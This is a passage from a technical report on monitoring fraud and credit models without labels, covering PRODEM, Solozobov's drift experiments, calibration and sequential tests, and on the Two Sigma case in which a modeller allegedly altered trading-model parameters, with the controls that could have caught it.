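Asking cardholders by phone to confirm blocked payments is cheaper than releasing a random sample of those payments, and many banks could treat the answers as labels. However, customers who answer may differ from those who don't, and a fraudster who has taken over the phone will confirm the payment. Random release avoids the first problem because the bank can observe the outcome of every payment in the sample.

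Lenders could use the same method by approving a few randomly chosen applicants who score below the cut-off. But a defaulted loan usually costs far more than a fraudulent card payment, and the lender would wait a year or more to learn whether these applicants repay.

### Predicting the fraud model's errors

Sethi and colleagues at Mastercard tried to detect a model's decline before the labels arrive, which they say often takes one to six months. Their system, PRODEM, uses a second model to predict when the fraud model will be wrong. The fraud model has to be fast and easy to explain, whereas the second model can be larger and slower because it does not approve payments. It receives the same inputs and learns both to imitate the fraud model's score and to estimate the probability that the fraud model's decision is wrong.

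A bank can turn these estimates into an alarm. PRODEM raises one when estimated false positives or the estimated ratio of false to correct flags rises by more than 25%, or when the estimated share of fraud by value that the model catches falls by more than 25%. For example, if the second model estimates that 200 of the fraud model's 1,000 flags are wrong in a normal month, and later that 300 of 1,000 are wrong, estimated false positives have risen by 50% and PRODEM raises an alarm.

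Sethi and colleagues evaluated PRODEM on nine months of card payment data and nine months of card account data. They trained the fraud model on the first two months and the error model on the third, then tested on the remaining six. On the payment data, 66% of the errors PRODEM predicted were real, and it found 64% of all errors. The better of two simpler methods, which use only the fraud model's uncertainty, reached 51% and 48%.

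PRODEM raised its alarm in the fourth test month on both data sets. The other methods, including tests for changes in the inputs, raised theirs in the fifth or sixth. The table compares PRODEM's estimates with what the labels later showed.

| Change from the first to the sixth test month | Actual | PRODEM's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, payment data | +201% | +170% |
| False positives, account data | +173% | +144% |
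| Share of fraud value caught, payment data | −56% | −34% |
| Share of fraud value caught, account data | −32% | −51% |

The estimates of false positives are accurate enough to reveal a problem. The estimates of fraud value are much rougher, too low on one data set and too high on the other. The published formula for fraud value also divides by the actual value of all fraud, which a bank does not know until the labels arrive.

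A lead of one or two months could prevent large losses, but two data sets are little evidence for it. The timing also depends on the alarm limits, because a monitor with a limit that is easier to reach will usually sound earlier, even if it is not the better monitor. Sethi and colleagues do not compare the methods at equal false alarm rates. Solozobov objects that PRODEM's monthly results are too coarse for decisions that banks have to make daily or weekly, and that outsiders cannot check them because the data are private.

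Label delay also affects the error model, which was trained on outcomes from the third month. If labels take up to six months to arrive, a bank would not have all of them until the ninth month, two months after PRODEM raised its alarm in the test. A bank could train on the labels that arrive early, but these may come from different kinds of fraud from those labelled later. Because the error model learns from past mistakes, it may also miss a new kind of fraud that resembles ordinary payments.

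A bank that releases a random share of its blocked payments could test PRODEM more thoroughly. It could compare the predicted errors with real outcomes for payments it would normally decline, and count how often the alarm sounds in months when the fraud model is working well.

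## What can be detected before outcomes are known: tests on loan and payment data

A monitor that needs no labels is hard to test on live data, because nobody yet knows whether the model has got worse. Researchers therefore take old records with known outcomes, alter them deliberately and check which monitors react. Oleg Solozobov, an independent researcher, has done this for both lending and fraud. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) used 1.37 million loans from the US platform Lending Club. Solozobov's study of the blind period used about 590,000 online payments from the public IEEE-CIS data set. Both papers are preprints by a single author, but the code is public, so others can rerun the experiments.

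### Altering old loans

Solozobov fitted a logistic regression to loans from 2008, left it unchanged, and used it to score the loans of each year from 2009 to 2018. Four monitors checked each year's data.

| Monitor | What it measures | Alarm limit | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score PSI | Change in the distribution of scores since 2008 | 0.25 | 1/6 |
| Feature PSI | Change in inputs such as income and loan amount since 2008 | 0.25 | 1/3 |
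| Entropy | How undecided the predictions are, from 0 (certain) to 1 (fifty-fifty) | 0.5 | 1/4 |
| Confidence KS | Largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions of the model's confidence | 0.15 | 1/4 |

The composite score is the sum of the weights of the monitors that exceed their limits. In 2009, for example, feature PSI and entropy exceeded theirs, so the score was 1/3 + 1/4 = 0.583.

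Solozobov then made three altered copies of the data. To imitate covariate drift, he added random noise to income, the debt-to-income ratio and the share of available credit in use. The noise grew from 0.3 standard deviations in 2009 to 2 standard deviations in 2013 and stayed at that level. To imitate concept drift, he left the inputs unchanged and flipped the recorded outcome (default or repayment) for 3% of loans in 2009, rising to 25% from 2013 on. The third copy combined the same noise with somewhat fewer flipped outcomes.

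The noise does not produce pure covariate drift, as the paper acknowledges. If the data show an income of $60,000 for borrowers who earn $30,000, people with a recorded income of $60,000 will default more often than before, so P(Y|X) changes too. The noise resembles a broken data feed more than a new group of customers.

### What moved and what did not

The table gives the results for loans made in 2013.

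| Monitor | Unaltered data | Noise in inputs | Noise and flipped outcomes | Flipped outcomes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score PSI | 1.029 | 1.211 | 1.211 | 1.029 |
| Feature PSI | 1.890 | 1.944 | 1.944 | 1.890 |
| Entropy | 0.765 | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.765 |
| Confidence KS | 0.406 | 0.380 | 0.380 | 0.406 |
| Composite score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Flipping outcomes did not change any monitor's value at all in any year. If the flips fell evenly on all loans, they would have doubled the 2013 default rate from 16% to about 33%. The monitors did not change because none of them uses outcomes, and Solozobov had left the inputs and scores untouched. He therefore presents the result as a check that outcomes had not leaked into the monitors, rather than as a discovery.

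The monitors did react to the noise, but a lender could hardly have distinguished their reaction from ordinary change. Feature PSI was already 0.506 in the unaltered data for 2009, twice its limit. From 2012 on, all four monitors exceeded their limits without any noise, so the composite score stayed at its maximum of 1. The noise changed the composite score only in 2011, raising it from 0.833 to 1.

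Solozobov therefore relies on the differences between the altered and unaltered data, which reached 0.92 for score PSI and 1.84 for feature PSI. A real lender has only one version of each year's loans, so it cannot calculate these differences. With noise added, feature PSI in 2013 was 1.944, slightly below the 1.958 for the unaltered 2018 data. The noise also lowered entropy and confidence KS in 2013, which a lender would have read as an improvement.

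Some of the saturation comes from the ten-year run, which Solozobov calls a stress test. A lender that refitted its model every year or two would see less natural drift. The entropy limit also looks too low for loans. For a predicted risk p, entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The actual default rate was at least 13% every year, and a model that correctly gave every borrower a 13% risk would have an entropy of 0.56, which is enough to set off the alarm.

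The payment data cover only 182 days and drifted much less. Feature PSI stayed below 0.07 in the unaltered data but rose to between 12.9 and 15.1 when Solozobov added noise to three of the 52 inputs. He counted the noise as detected in all five test months. In another copy of the data, he relabelled more and more fraudulent payments as legitimate, until the recorded fraud rate in the last month was 0.2% instead of 3.4%. The monitors' readings were again identical to those on the unaltered data.

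A feature PSI of 13 is suspiciously high. The noise added in the first month, 0.3 standard deviations, would produce a PSI of only about 0.004 in an input with a bell-shaped distribution. Most payments probably share the same value of some input, so even slight noise moves them all into other bands. The result is good evidence that feature PSI detects a corrupted field, but weak evidence that it detects gradual changes in how customers behave.

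Solozobov's definition of detection is also lenient. He combined the monitors with the number and age of the available labels into one score, and counted a drift as detected if this score was more than 0.05 lower than on an unaltered copy of the data. A bank has no such copy for comparison, and its score would fall from 0.75 to 0.29 over the five months even without drift, mainly because its labels would become older and fewer.

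### Why no better monitor would have helped

The zero does not depend on the choice of monitors. The argument has four steps:

1. The model is frozen, so a case's inputs, X, completely determine its score, f(X).
2. Suppose P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same. The inputs then have the same distribution as before the change, and so do the scores.
3. Anything a monitor calculates from inputs and scores, however elaborate, therefore also has the same distribution as before.
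4. The monitor is exactly as likely to raise an alarm after the change as before it. If its false alarm rate is 5%, it has a 5% chance of "detecting" the change.

In the example at the start of this report, a fifth of borrowers were self-employed, and their default rate rose from 6% to 12%. A lender with 1,000 borrowers has 800 scores of 2% and 200 scores of 6% both before and after the rise, so no calculation on these scores can show whether the current default rate for self-employed borrowers is 6% or 12%. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) reaches the same conclusion about estimating a model's accuracy, which no method can do in general without assumptions about the model or the type of change.

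The argument also applies to comparisons between frozen models. Solozobov suggests comparing several models and treating new disagreement between them as a sign of manipulation. But if all the models are frozen, their disagreement is calculated only from X, so it stays the same when P(X) does. The comparison can reveal concept drift if the lender has retrained one of the models on recent outcomes, because that model has learned from new labels.

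In practice, P(X) rarely stays exactly the same. A new type of fraud usually changes the inputs, but the change can be too small to notice. If fraudsters add 500 payments of a new kind to the 4.2 million a day in the earlier illustration, these make up about 0.01% of the total. Detection also depends on which inputs the monitor receives. An attack that looks normal in amounts and shops may stand out in data about the device, so recording more about each payment can make some concept drift visible.

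### Labels, early signs and assumptions

The most reliable solution is to obtain some labels. Suppose the lender checks 200 self-employed borrowers whose loans have matured. At the old default rate, it would expect 12 defaults, with a standard deviation of 3.4. At the new rate, it would expect about 24, which is 3.6 standard deviations higher. A small sample is therefore enough to detect the change, but the lender has to wait for the loans to mature.

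For payments, Solozobov tentatively suggests checking a sample of outcomes at least every 30 days instead of waiting 120 to 180 days for all the labels. The 30-day figure depends on a decay rate he chose, at which evidence loses half its value in about 35 days.

An early proxy for the outcome, such as missed loan payments, can shorten the wait. According to Solozobov, the payment company Stripe uses customer disputes and the results of extra identity checks. A proxy is reliable only while its relation to the final outcome stays the same. For example, if customers normally report 30% of frauds within a week, a bank that receives 300 reports can estimate that there were 1,000 frauds. If a new button in the bank's app raises that share to 45%, the same 1,000 frauds lead to 450 reports, and the bank wrongly estimates 1,500.

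The remaining option is to assume something about how P(X) and P(Y|X) are connected. The simplest assumption is that P(Y|X) has not changed, so only the mix of cases matters. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, allow the outcome rate and a few inputs to change together, and prove that unlabelled data are then enough to identify the change. But a lender still needs outcomes to check whether the assumption itself is true.

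### Estimating accuracy from the scores

If scores are accurate probabilities, a bank can use them to estimate how often its decisions are right. Suppose a fraud model gives three payments scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and the cut-off is 0.5. The bank flags the first two, and these flags are correct with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7. It lets the third through, which is correct with probability 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The expected accuracy is

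(0.9 + 0.7 + 0.8)/3 = 0.8

This estimate is called average confidence. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues proved in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (2025) that, if the scores are calibrated on the current data, the estimate is right on average and converges to the true accuracy as the number of cases grows. In their experiments with artificial data under covariate drift, it beat more complicated methods in many cases, but the best method varied. The errors of average confidence and similar estimates often rose in proportion to the calibration error.

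Accuracy is not very informative for fraud, because if 0.08% of payments are fraudulent, a model that flags nothing is right 99.92% of the time. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to other measures, including precision, the share of flags that are correct, and recall, the share of frauds caught. In the example, the two flagged payments contain an expected 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 frauds, so the estimated precision is 1.6/2, or 80%. The payment that went through adds an expected 0.2 missed frauds, so the estimated recall is about 1.6/1.8, or 89%.

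The method also gives the probability of each possible number of correct decisions. If three decisions have probabilities 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 of being right, all three are right with probability 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504, and exactly two are right with probability 0.398. In batches of 1,000 decisions that are each 80% likely to be right, accuracy will be between about 77.5% and 82.5% in 95% of batches. This range is too narrow if a recession makes many borrowers default together.

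Suppose genuine customers start making payments that look like the first one, so that only half of the payments with a score of 0.9 are fraudulent. The true expected accuracy drops to (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.8)/3 = 0.67, but the estimate remains 0.8 because the scores have not changed. Kivimäki and colleagues describe concept drift as typical of fraud detection, so the estimate is least dependable where fraudsters are adapting to the model.

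### How calibration can fail without concept drift

Calibration can also fail when P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose a crude model gives everybody a 4% risk of default. Half the borrowers are salaried with a true risk of 2%, and half are self-employed with a true risk of 6%, so the score is calibrated. If 80% of new borrowers are self-employed and each group's risk stays the same, the average risk rises to 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 2% = 5.2%, but the model still predicts 4%.

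A lender that records which borrowers are self-employed can correct for a rise in their share by recalibrating on old loans, giving more weight to loans to self-employed borrowers so that the mix matches today's. Weighting cannot help if the old data contain no self-employed borrowers. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, developed a method for estimating performance under covariate shift from unlabelled tabular data, the kind lenders usually have.

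Estimating a model's error rate from its average confidence gives too low a figure when the model is overconfident. If a model is 90% confident on average but right only 80% of the time, the estimated error rate is 10% when the true rate is 20%. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) discusses this problem for radar, but it applies equally to payments.

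Garg and colleagues use a threshold to reduce this dependence on exact probabilities. Suppose a model was right on 900 of 1,000 past loans with known outcomes. The lender finds the confidence level that the model exceeded on 900 of those loans, say 0.72. If the model's confidence exceeds 0.72 on 870 of the next 1,000 loans, its estimated accuracy is 87%. The radar study points out that this method, like average confidence, works only if P(Y|X) has not changed.

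Many fraud scores are not probabilities. Solozobov, for example, trained his payment model as if half of all payments were fraudulent, because it would otherwise have given almost every payment a score near zero. Only 2.5% of the training payments were fraudulent, so a payment with a 2.5% risk of fraud would get a score of about 50%. A bank with such a model has to use past labels to convert the scores into probabilities before it can estimate accuracy from them.

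### Why repeated checks need a different test

Repeating one test over time raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing many segments at once does, because random variation can trigger one in any test. A lender that tests a fresh batch of loans at the 5% level every month has a 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Testing all the data collected so far, instead of only the latest batch, slows this increase but doesn't stop it. The chance of at least one false alarm is then about 19% after ten equally spaced tests and 25% after twenty, and it approaches 100% if the lender keeps testing indefinitely.

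In simulations in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023), repeated t-tests without a correction raised false alarms far more often than the intended 5% of the time, while methods based on cumulative sums stayed close to 5%. When the user was willing to tolerate a small loss of accuracy, a t-test with a corrected significance level was among the most reliable methods.

A sequential test limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, however often the lender looks. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who bets that something has changed. The gambler starts with €1. If nothing has changed, every bet is fair, so the gambler's expected wealth stays at €1. Mathematicians call a process of this kind a martingale. A result known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever getting rich:

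P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

If the alarm sounds at €20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, even if the lender checks after every loan for years.

For the self-employed borrowers, the old default rate is 6% and the suspected new rate is 12%. After each loan matures, the lender multiplies the gambler's wealth by the probability of the outcome at the new rate divided by its probability at the old one. A default multiplies the wealth by 0.12/0.06 = 2, and a repayment multiplies it by 0.88/0.94 = 0.936, so ten or eleven repayments in a row halve it. At the old rate the bet is fair, because 0.06 × 2 + 0.94 × 0.936 = 1. If the true rate is 12% from the start, the wealth reaches €20 after about 130 loans on average.

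The guarantee makes the test slow to detect a late change. If the default rate stays at 6% for the first 1,000 loans, the gambler will typically have lost almost everything by then, and may need more than 900 further loans to reach €20. The cumulative sum described earlier never falls below zero, which is like giving the gambler a new euro after every bad run. It therefore reacts faster to a late change, but it will eventually raise a false alarm even if the default rate never changes.

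Solozobov's loan experiment includes a running total with the same alarm limit of 20, and on unaltered data the total had reached 26.74 by 2018. This alarm is not a formal test result, because the 5% guarantee applies only if the bets are fair when nothing has changed, and Solozobov describes his total as a heuristic.

The same idea works for estimates. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance. *Alignment Monitoring* (2025) uses confidence sequences, which are upper and lower bounds that, with high probability, contain the true value at every point in time. A lender can check these bounds at any time and act as soon as they exclude the predicted default rate, though at any given moment they are wider than an ordinary interval.

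### Separating harmful drift from harmless drift

A sequential test limits false alarms about whatever it measures, but a test on inputs can still raise many correct alarms about harmless changes. *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues, 2022) reports harmless changes of this kind in sales forecasting, where labels arrive after a week. Every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on inputs and predictions was highly significant, yet forecast accuracy was stable. The tests were significant because the samples were so large. With 332,000 cases in each sample, a gap of 0.0033 between the two cumulative distributions was enough. The data cover only a few weeks of March 2022, so the study could not test whether drift gives warning of a real decline in accuracy.

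Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues addressed this problem in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024). According to Solozobov's summary, their method replaces the missing labels with estimates from an error model like the one in PRODEM. A sequential test then checks for a lasting rise in the estimated error. This reduces alarms about harmless changes. For example, if a lender's customers become younger but the estimated error stays at 5%, the test should not raise an alarm.

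The limit on false alarms applies to the true error only while the error estimates remain accurate on new data. Under pure concept drift, the inputs stay the same, so the error model estimates the same errors as before and the method misses the drift.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) used conformal test martingales. The monitor measures how unusual each new case is, for example by the gap between the score and the outcome, and ranks it among the earlier cases. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, a new loan is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks among 99 earlier ones. The test tracks the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets that each new loan will take one of the five most unusual ranks. Under exchangeability, the gambler gains nothing on average. If new loans keep taking those ranks, the gambler's wealth grows and triggers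 an alarm. Ville's inequality again limits the chance of a false alarm.

An ordinary test of this kind would also react to a harmless change in the mix of customers. Prinster and colleagues weight the ranks to allow for mild covariate drift. According to Solozobov's summary, their method adapts to such drift as the data arrive, detects harmful changes quickly, and identifies them as either concept drift or extreme covariate drift. The distinction is useful because extreme covariate drift means the model is scoring people unlike any in its training data. The lender may want to return to manual decisions for those people.

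The impossibility argument also applies to this method. If the monitor measures unusualness from inputs and scores alone, pure concept drift leaves the ranks as random as before. The monitor can detect such drift only if its measure includes outcomes. For a loan with a twelve-month default label, the first useful bet then comes a year after the lender made the loan.

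## Two Sigma's altered trading models

The statistical tests described so far assume that the model stays the same while the cases or their outcomes change. At Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund firm that trades on computer models' forecasts, an employee allegedly changed the models. A January 2025 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises investment firms, describes how this could happen. Investment Executive reported that Two Sigma settled without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to pay a $90 million penalty.

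### Locked code and open parameters

A trading model consists of code, which sets out the calculation, and parameters, which are the numbers the calculation uses, such as the weight given to last week's price change in a forecast. Two Sigma locked the code of its live models, but according to the SEC's order, it kept the parameters of its machine-learning models in a database that many employees could edit. Changing a number there could alter a forecast as much as rewriting the code.

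Staff warned of the weakness in March 2019. Two Sigma took four years to deal with it, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025). "Doing nothing for years is not the answer," said Sanjay Wadhwa, then acting head of enforcement at the SEC.

In 2022 the firm tried to remedy this with a procedure in which modellers submitted a ticket to request a parameter change. It failed because the staff who handled the tickets made the changes without reviewing them, so the modeller still decided alone. If a modeller requests a change from 0.32 to 0, a database administrator can check that the new value is typed correctly, but cannot tell from the ticket how the change will affect the model's forecasts.

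The SEC found that between November 2021 and August 2023, one modeller changed parameters that kept fourteen live models from duplicating others. Some funds earned over $400 million more than they would have with the approved parameters, and others about $165 million less. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million. The firm's own earlier figures were gains of $450 million and losses of $170 million, according to Our Town Downtown's *Feds Seek to Seize UES Condo from Chinese Whiz after Indictment*. These add up to the $620 million of unexpected gains and losses that Levine (2023), in *Two Sigma Had a Rogue Calibrator*, quoted from the first press reports.

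Monitoring total profit would have been of little use, because the changes raised it by more than $235 million. The gains do not show that the altered models were better. If a change doubles a bet that was going to make $50 million in one fund and lose $20 million in another, the first fund earns $50 million more and the second loses $20 million more, although the forecasts are no more accurate. The gains also did not make up for the losses, because the gains went to other funds, including some in which employees invest.

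### What a decorrelation parameter does

A firm that combines many forecasts wants each new model to add something the others lack. One way to ensure this is to subtract part of an existing model's forecast from the new one. Two Sigma's own method may be more complicated, but a simple version is

h = f − k × g

where f is the new model's raw forecast, g is the existing model's forecast, h is the forecast the firm uses, and k is the decorrelation parameter. If the new model forecasts a rise of 0.30% in a share, the existing model forecasts 0.20%, and k is 0.32, the firm uses 0.30% − 0.32 × 0.20%, or 0.236%. If somebody sets k to zero, it uses 0.30%.

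Correlation measures how closely two series move together, from −1 to 1. If f and g vary equally and have a correlation of ρ, the correlation between h and g is

(ρ − k) / √(1 − 2ρk + k²)

The next table assumes that ρ is 0.5 and that f and g are equally accurate. Accuracy here means the correlation between a forecast and the later price change, and the table gives it as a percentage of the existing model's accuracy.

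| k | Correlation of h with the existing model | Accuracy of h alone | Accuracy of the best combination of h and g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 58% | 115% |
| 0.32 | 0.20 | 77% | 115% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 100% | 115% |

Setting k to zero makes the new model look much more accurate on its own, because its forecasts now include information already in the existing model's. The best combination of the two models is no more accurate than before. A firm that saw the higher accuracy but still assumed a correlation of 0.2 would expect the pair to be 29% more accurate than the existing model alone, when the real gain is 15%. It might then trade more on these forecasts than they justify. It would also count the existing model's forecast twice, once directly and once through the new model.

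### The charges against Jian Wu

On 11 September 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors brought separate cases against Jian Wu, a former senior vice president at Two Sigma. According to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), Wu told the firm that at least fourteen models he had created or helped create produced unique forecasts. The SEC alleges that his undisclosed changes made them effectively replicate the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. The firm then bought and sold securities in amounts, concentrations and frequencies it had not intended.

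Wu's alleged motive was pay. Jonathan Stempel of Reuters reported that Two Sigma required new models to add predictions rather than duplicate existing ones, and used Wu's models more because it believed they met this requirement. According to the authorities, Wu was paid $23.5 million for 2022. In a court petition, he had put his pay at $4.2 million for 2020 and $2.8 million for 2021.

The indictment also alleges that Wu secretly tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after release, and that, once the firm had uncovered the scheme, he changed parameters again to hide what he had done (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*).

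Wu denied responsibility for the losses in that petition, which he filed in December 2023, long before he was charged. He asked the court to make Two Sigma name the employees who had talked about him to investors and journalists, so that he could sue those employees for defamation. He blamed the losses on "abysmally weak controls" and reckless investment decisions, and said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval.

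The SEC's findings support his claim that the controls were weak. But being able to change a parameter is not the same as having the firm's permission, and it does not explain the alleged misstatements about what the models did. If Two Sigma has a complete record of past changes, it could find out whether unapproved changes were common by counting how many other researchers altered live models without approval.

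The SEC wants Wu to give up his gains with interest, pay a penalty and leave the investment advice business. Prosecutors charged him with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, each of which carries up to 20 years in prison, and they want to seize his Manhattan apartment. They described him as a fugitive when they announced the charges. Neither the SEC nor prosecutors appear to have announced a further step by early December 2026. Investment Executive's *Quant developer allegedly duped firm* notes that the allegations are unproven and that Wu is presumed innocent of the criminal charges.

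### Would the correlations have given it away?

According to the SEC's order, the changes came to light when Two Sigma began to monitor the database. Stempel describes an earlier step, in which employees noticed in 2023 that Wu's models were more closely correlated with others than expected, which led to an investigation. Both accounts can be true, since the correlations could have raised suspicion and monitoring the database could have confirmed it. By then, the first alleged changes were more than a year old.

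An example shows why a correlation alarm might be slow. Suppose the firm records one number per model each day, such as the profit its forecasts would have made. A new model should have a correlation of 0.2 with an existing one, but over 60 trading days the firm measures 0.5. To judge whether chance could explain the difference, a statistician first converts each correlation r with Fisher's formula:

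F(r) = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

This turns 0.5 into 0.549 and 0.2 into 0.203. The converted value has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n independent days, so the difference in standard errors is

z = (0.549 − 0.203) × √57 ≈ 2.6

A difference at least this large, in either direction, occurs by chance in about 0.9% of samples, so it is notable for a single model. But a firm that checks 300 unaltered models should expect two or three such differences. If it compares every pair of models, it should expect about 400 among the 44,850 pairs.

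The firm could raise its limit to 3.8, which keeps the chance of any false alarm among the 300 models at about 5%. An altered model would then have a 50% chance of crossing the limit after about 120 trading days, and a 90% chance after about 215, which is most of a year. The delay is longer if the daily figures are not independent. If 60 days carry only as much information as 20 independent ones, z drops from 2.6 to 1.4. The outputs of many models may also become more similar during a market crisis without any tampering.

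Grouping the results by modeller makes them much more informative. With a limit of 2.6, about seven of fourteen models altered in this way would raise an alarm in a 60-day period, while a colleague's fourteen unaltered models would together raise one alarm in about eight periods. Seven alarms from one person's models would therefore justify an investigation, even if each were weak evidence alone.

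The firm can also compare the forecasts share by share instead of using one number a day. If both models cover 3,000 shares, the forecasts might carry only as much information as 200 independent ones, because many shares move together. A rise in the correlation from 0.2 to 0.5 would still give a z-score of 4.9 on the first day. The true correlation also varies from day to day, so the firm would need to know its normal range, but it could plausibly find the change within days.

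These calculations depend on someone choosing the right quantity to monitor. If a modeller changed how strongly a model reacts to company news, its correlation with every other model might barely change.

### An exact check of the parameters

Paired re-scoring, which runs the live model and a stored copy of the approved version on the same inputs, works for any kind of change. In the earlier example, the live model forecasts 0.30% and the approved copy forecasts 0.236%, so one pair of forecasts is enough to show that something has changed.

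The firm can also skip the forecasts and check the parameters. A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, in this case 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files that share one. The check has four steps:

1. When the firm approves a model, a program writes its code and parameters to a file in a fixed order and format, and calculates the hash.
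2. The firm stores this hash where modellers cannot change it.
3. Before the live model makes a forecast, the system builds the file again from the code and the database and recalculates the hash.
4. If the two hashes differ, the system refuses to use the parameters and alerts someone outside the modeller's team.

A simple sum of the parameters could miss a change. Someone who lowered k from 0.32 to 0 could keep the sum the same by raising an unused parameter from 0 to 0.32. A hash of the parameters would change, but the hash has to cover every part of the system that can affect the forecast. At Two Sigma, a hash of the locked code alone would have matched throughout, because the alleged changes were in the database.

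| Check | Time needed to notice the change | False alarms among 300 unaltered models | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of daily results, limit of 2.6 | Around 60 trading days | Two or three per 60-day period | Changes that leave the correlation alone |
| Paired re-scoring | The first forecast that differs | None, if both runs use identical data and settings | Changes that take effect only in rare market conditions |
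| Hash of code and parameters | The next check | None, if the file format is fixed | Faulty input data, or a bad model that the firm approved |

The hash check can find an edited parameter without correlation monitoring, but the firm still needs correlations to judge whether an approved model does what its author claimed. If the allegation about misleading test data is true, a model could have passed approval on false evidence and still matched its hash every day. The person who approves a model should therefore choose the test data and run the tests.

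Anyone who can edit both the parameters and the stored hash can also make them match. A digital signature prevents this. The approver signs the hash with a secret key, and the live system verifies the signature with the matching public key. A modeller who alters the file can calculate its new hash but cannot sign it without the secret key.

An old version of a model would still have a valid signature, so someone could quietly restore one the firm had withdrawn. The signed file should include a version number, and the live system should accept only the version listed as current.

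The check also has to run often. If it runs every night at ten, a modeller can alter a parameter in the morning and restore it before the evening. The system should store the hash with each forecast, in a log that people can add to but not delete from. Such a log would also have preserved evidence of the later changes that prosecutors say Wu made to hide the earlier ones.

Some firms refit their parameters every night, so no person can approve each new set. These firms can instead approve the fitting program and a permitted range for each parameter, and let the program sign its results. A value outside the range would need a person's approval. The decorrelation parameter could have a narrow range, or the firm could leave it out of the nightly fitting.

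### Matching every change with an approval

Modellers should propose changes to their models, because they understand the models best. But their pay depends on how the models seem to perform, so someone else should approve the changes, and a third person or an automatic program should install them. Under this separation of duties, a modeller who wants to make a hidden change needs the help of at least one other person.

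The firm already divided some of this work between two groups. *A Hedge-Fund Billionaire's Two Bitter Wars*, a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times, describes how one founder, John Overdeck, led the modellers, while the other, David Siegel, had engineers who built the trading systems. The parameter database let modellers get around this division. In March 2023 the firm disclosed that a dispute between the founders was hampering important research and engineering projects. Wu attributed the weak controls to this dispute. That is possible, but he has an obvious interest in blaming the firm's management.

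Separation of duties works only if the reviewer examines the change. A useful request would show the old and new values, the modeller's reason, and a paired comparison of forecasts on recent data. For a change of k from 0.32 to 0, the comparison would show the correlation with the existing model rising from 0.2 to 0.5, which would give the reviewer good reason to refuse. If the request showed only the parameter's name and a zero, the reviewer would probably approve it, especially after fifty harmless requests.

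Reconciliation then checks whether people followed the procedure. Every day, a program compares the changes in the database's own log with the list of approvals. It starts from the log because starting from the tickets would miss changes that nobody had requested.

| Change in the database | Approval on file | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, k from 0.32 to 0.30 | Model A, k to 0.30 | Nothing, the two match |
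| Model B, k from 0.32 to 0 | None | Stop using the new value and investigate |
| Model C, k from 0.32 to 0.03 | Model C, k to 0.30 | Correct the value and find out whether it was a typing error |
| None | Model D, k to 0.25 | Find out why nobody made the approved change |

Under the 2022 ticket procedure, this comparison would have missed a harmful change that had a ticket if the program had treated tickets as approvals. An approval should count only if it names someone other than the requester and is attached to the test results that person reviewed.

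Sometimes a modeller needs to change a parameter within minutes, for instance after a stock exchange changes its trading hours. The firm can grant access that expires the same day and have a second person review the change by the next morning. If emergency requests become frequent, the firm should check whether people are using them to avoid the normal review.

The firm can also review a model before paying a large bonus based on it. Wu's reported pay rose more than eightfold between 2021 and 2022, which would have been a good time for an independent reviewer to rerun his models from the approved files. Delaying part of the payment also helps. Stempel reports that Two Sigma cancelled $8 million of Wu's performance grants for 2021 and 2022 but had not recovered $17.8 million in cash bonuses for those years.

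When the hash check fails, the firm can return to the last signed version of that model and keep trading with the others. Limits on orders are no substitute, because a duplicated forecast can lead to thousands of trades of ordinary size. Switching the model off entirely is risky, because the target portfolio would change and the firm might have to sell a large position quickly. The firm should also keep the altered parameters as evidence instead of overwriting them. It can then rerun the altered and approved versions on the old market data to estimate how much each fund gained or lost.

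## Runaway orders: Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022

In 2012, obsolete program code at Knight Capital, a US broker, kept trading when it should have stopped. In 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm typed a number into the wrong field. Neither firm's runaway orders came from a model that learns from data, but the controls that failed act on the orders a firm sends, whatever produced them. A firm needs the same controls if a learning model places its orders. These controls would miss altered parameters, like those at Two Sigma, as long as the orders stayed ordinary in size and number.

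### Knight: one server out of eight

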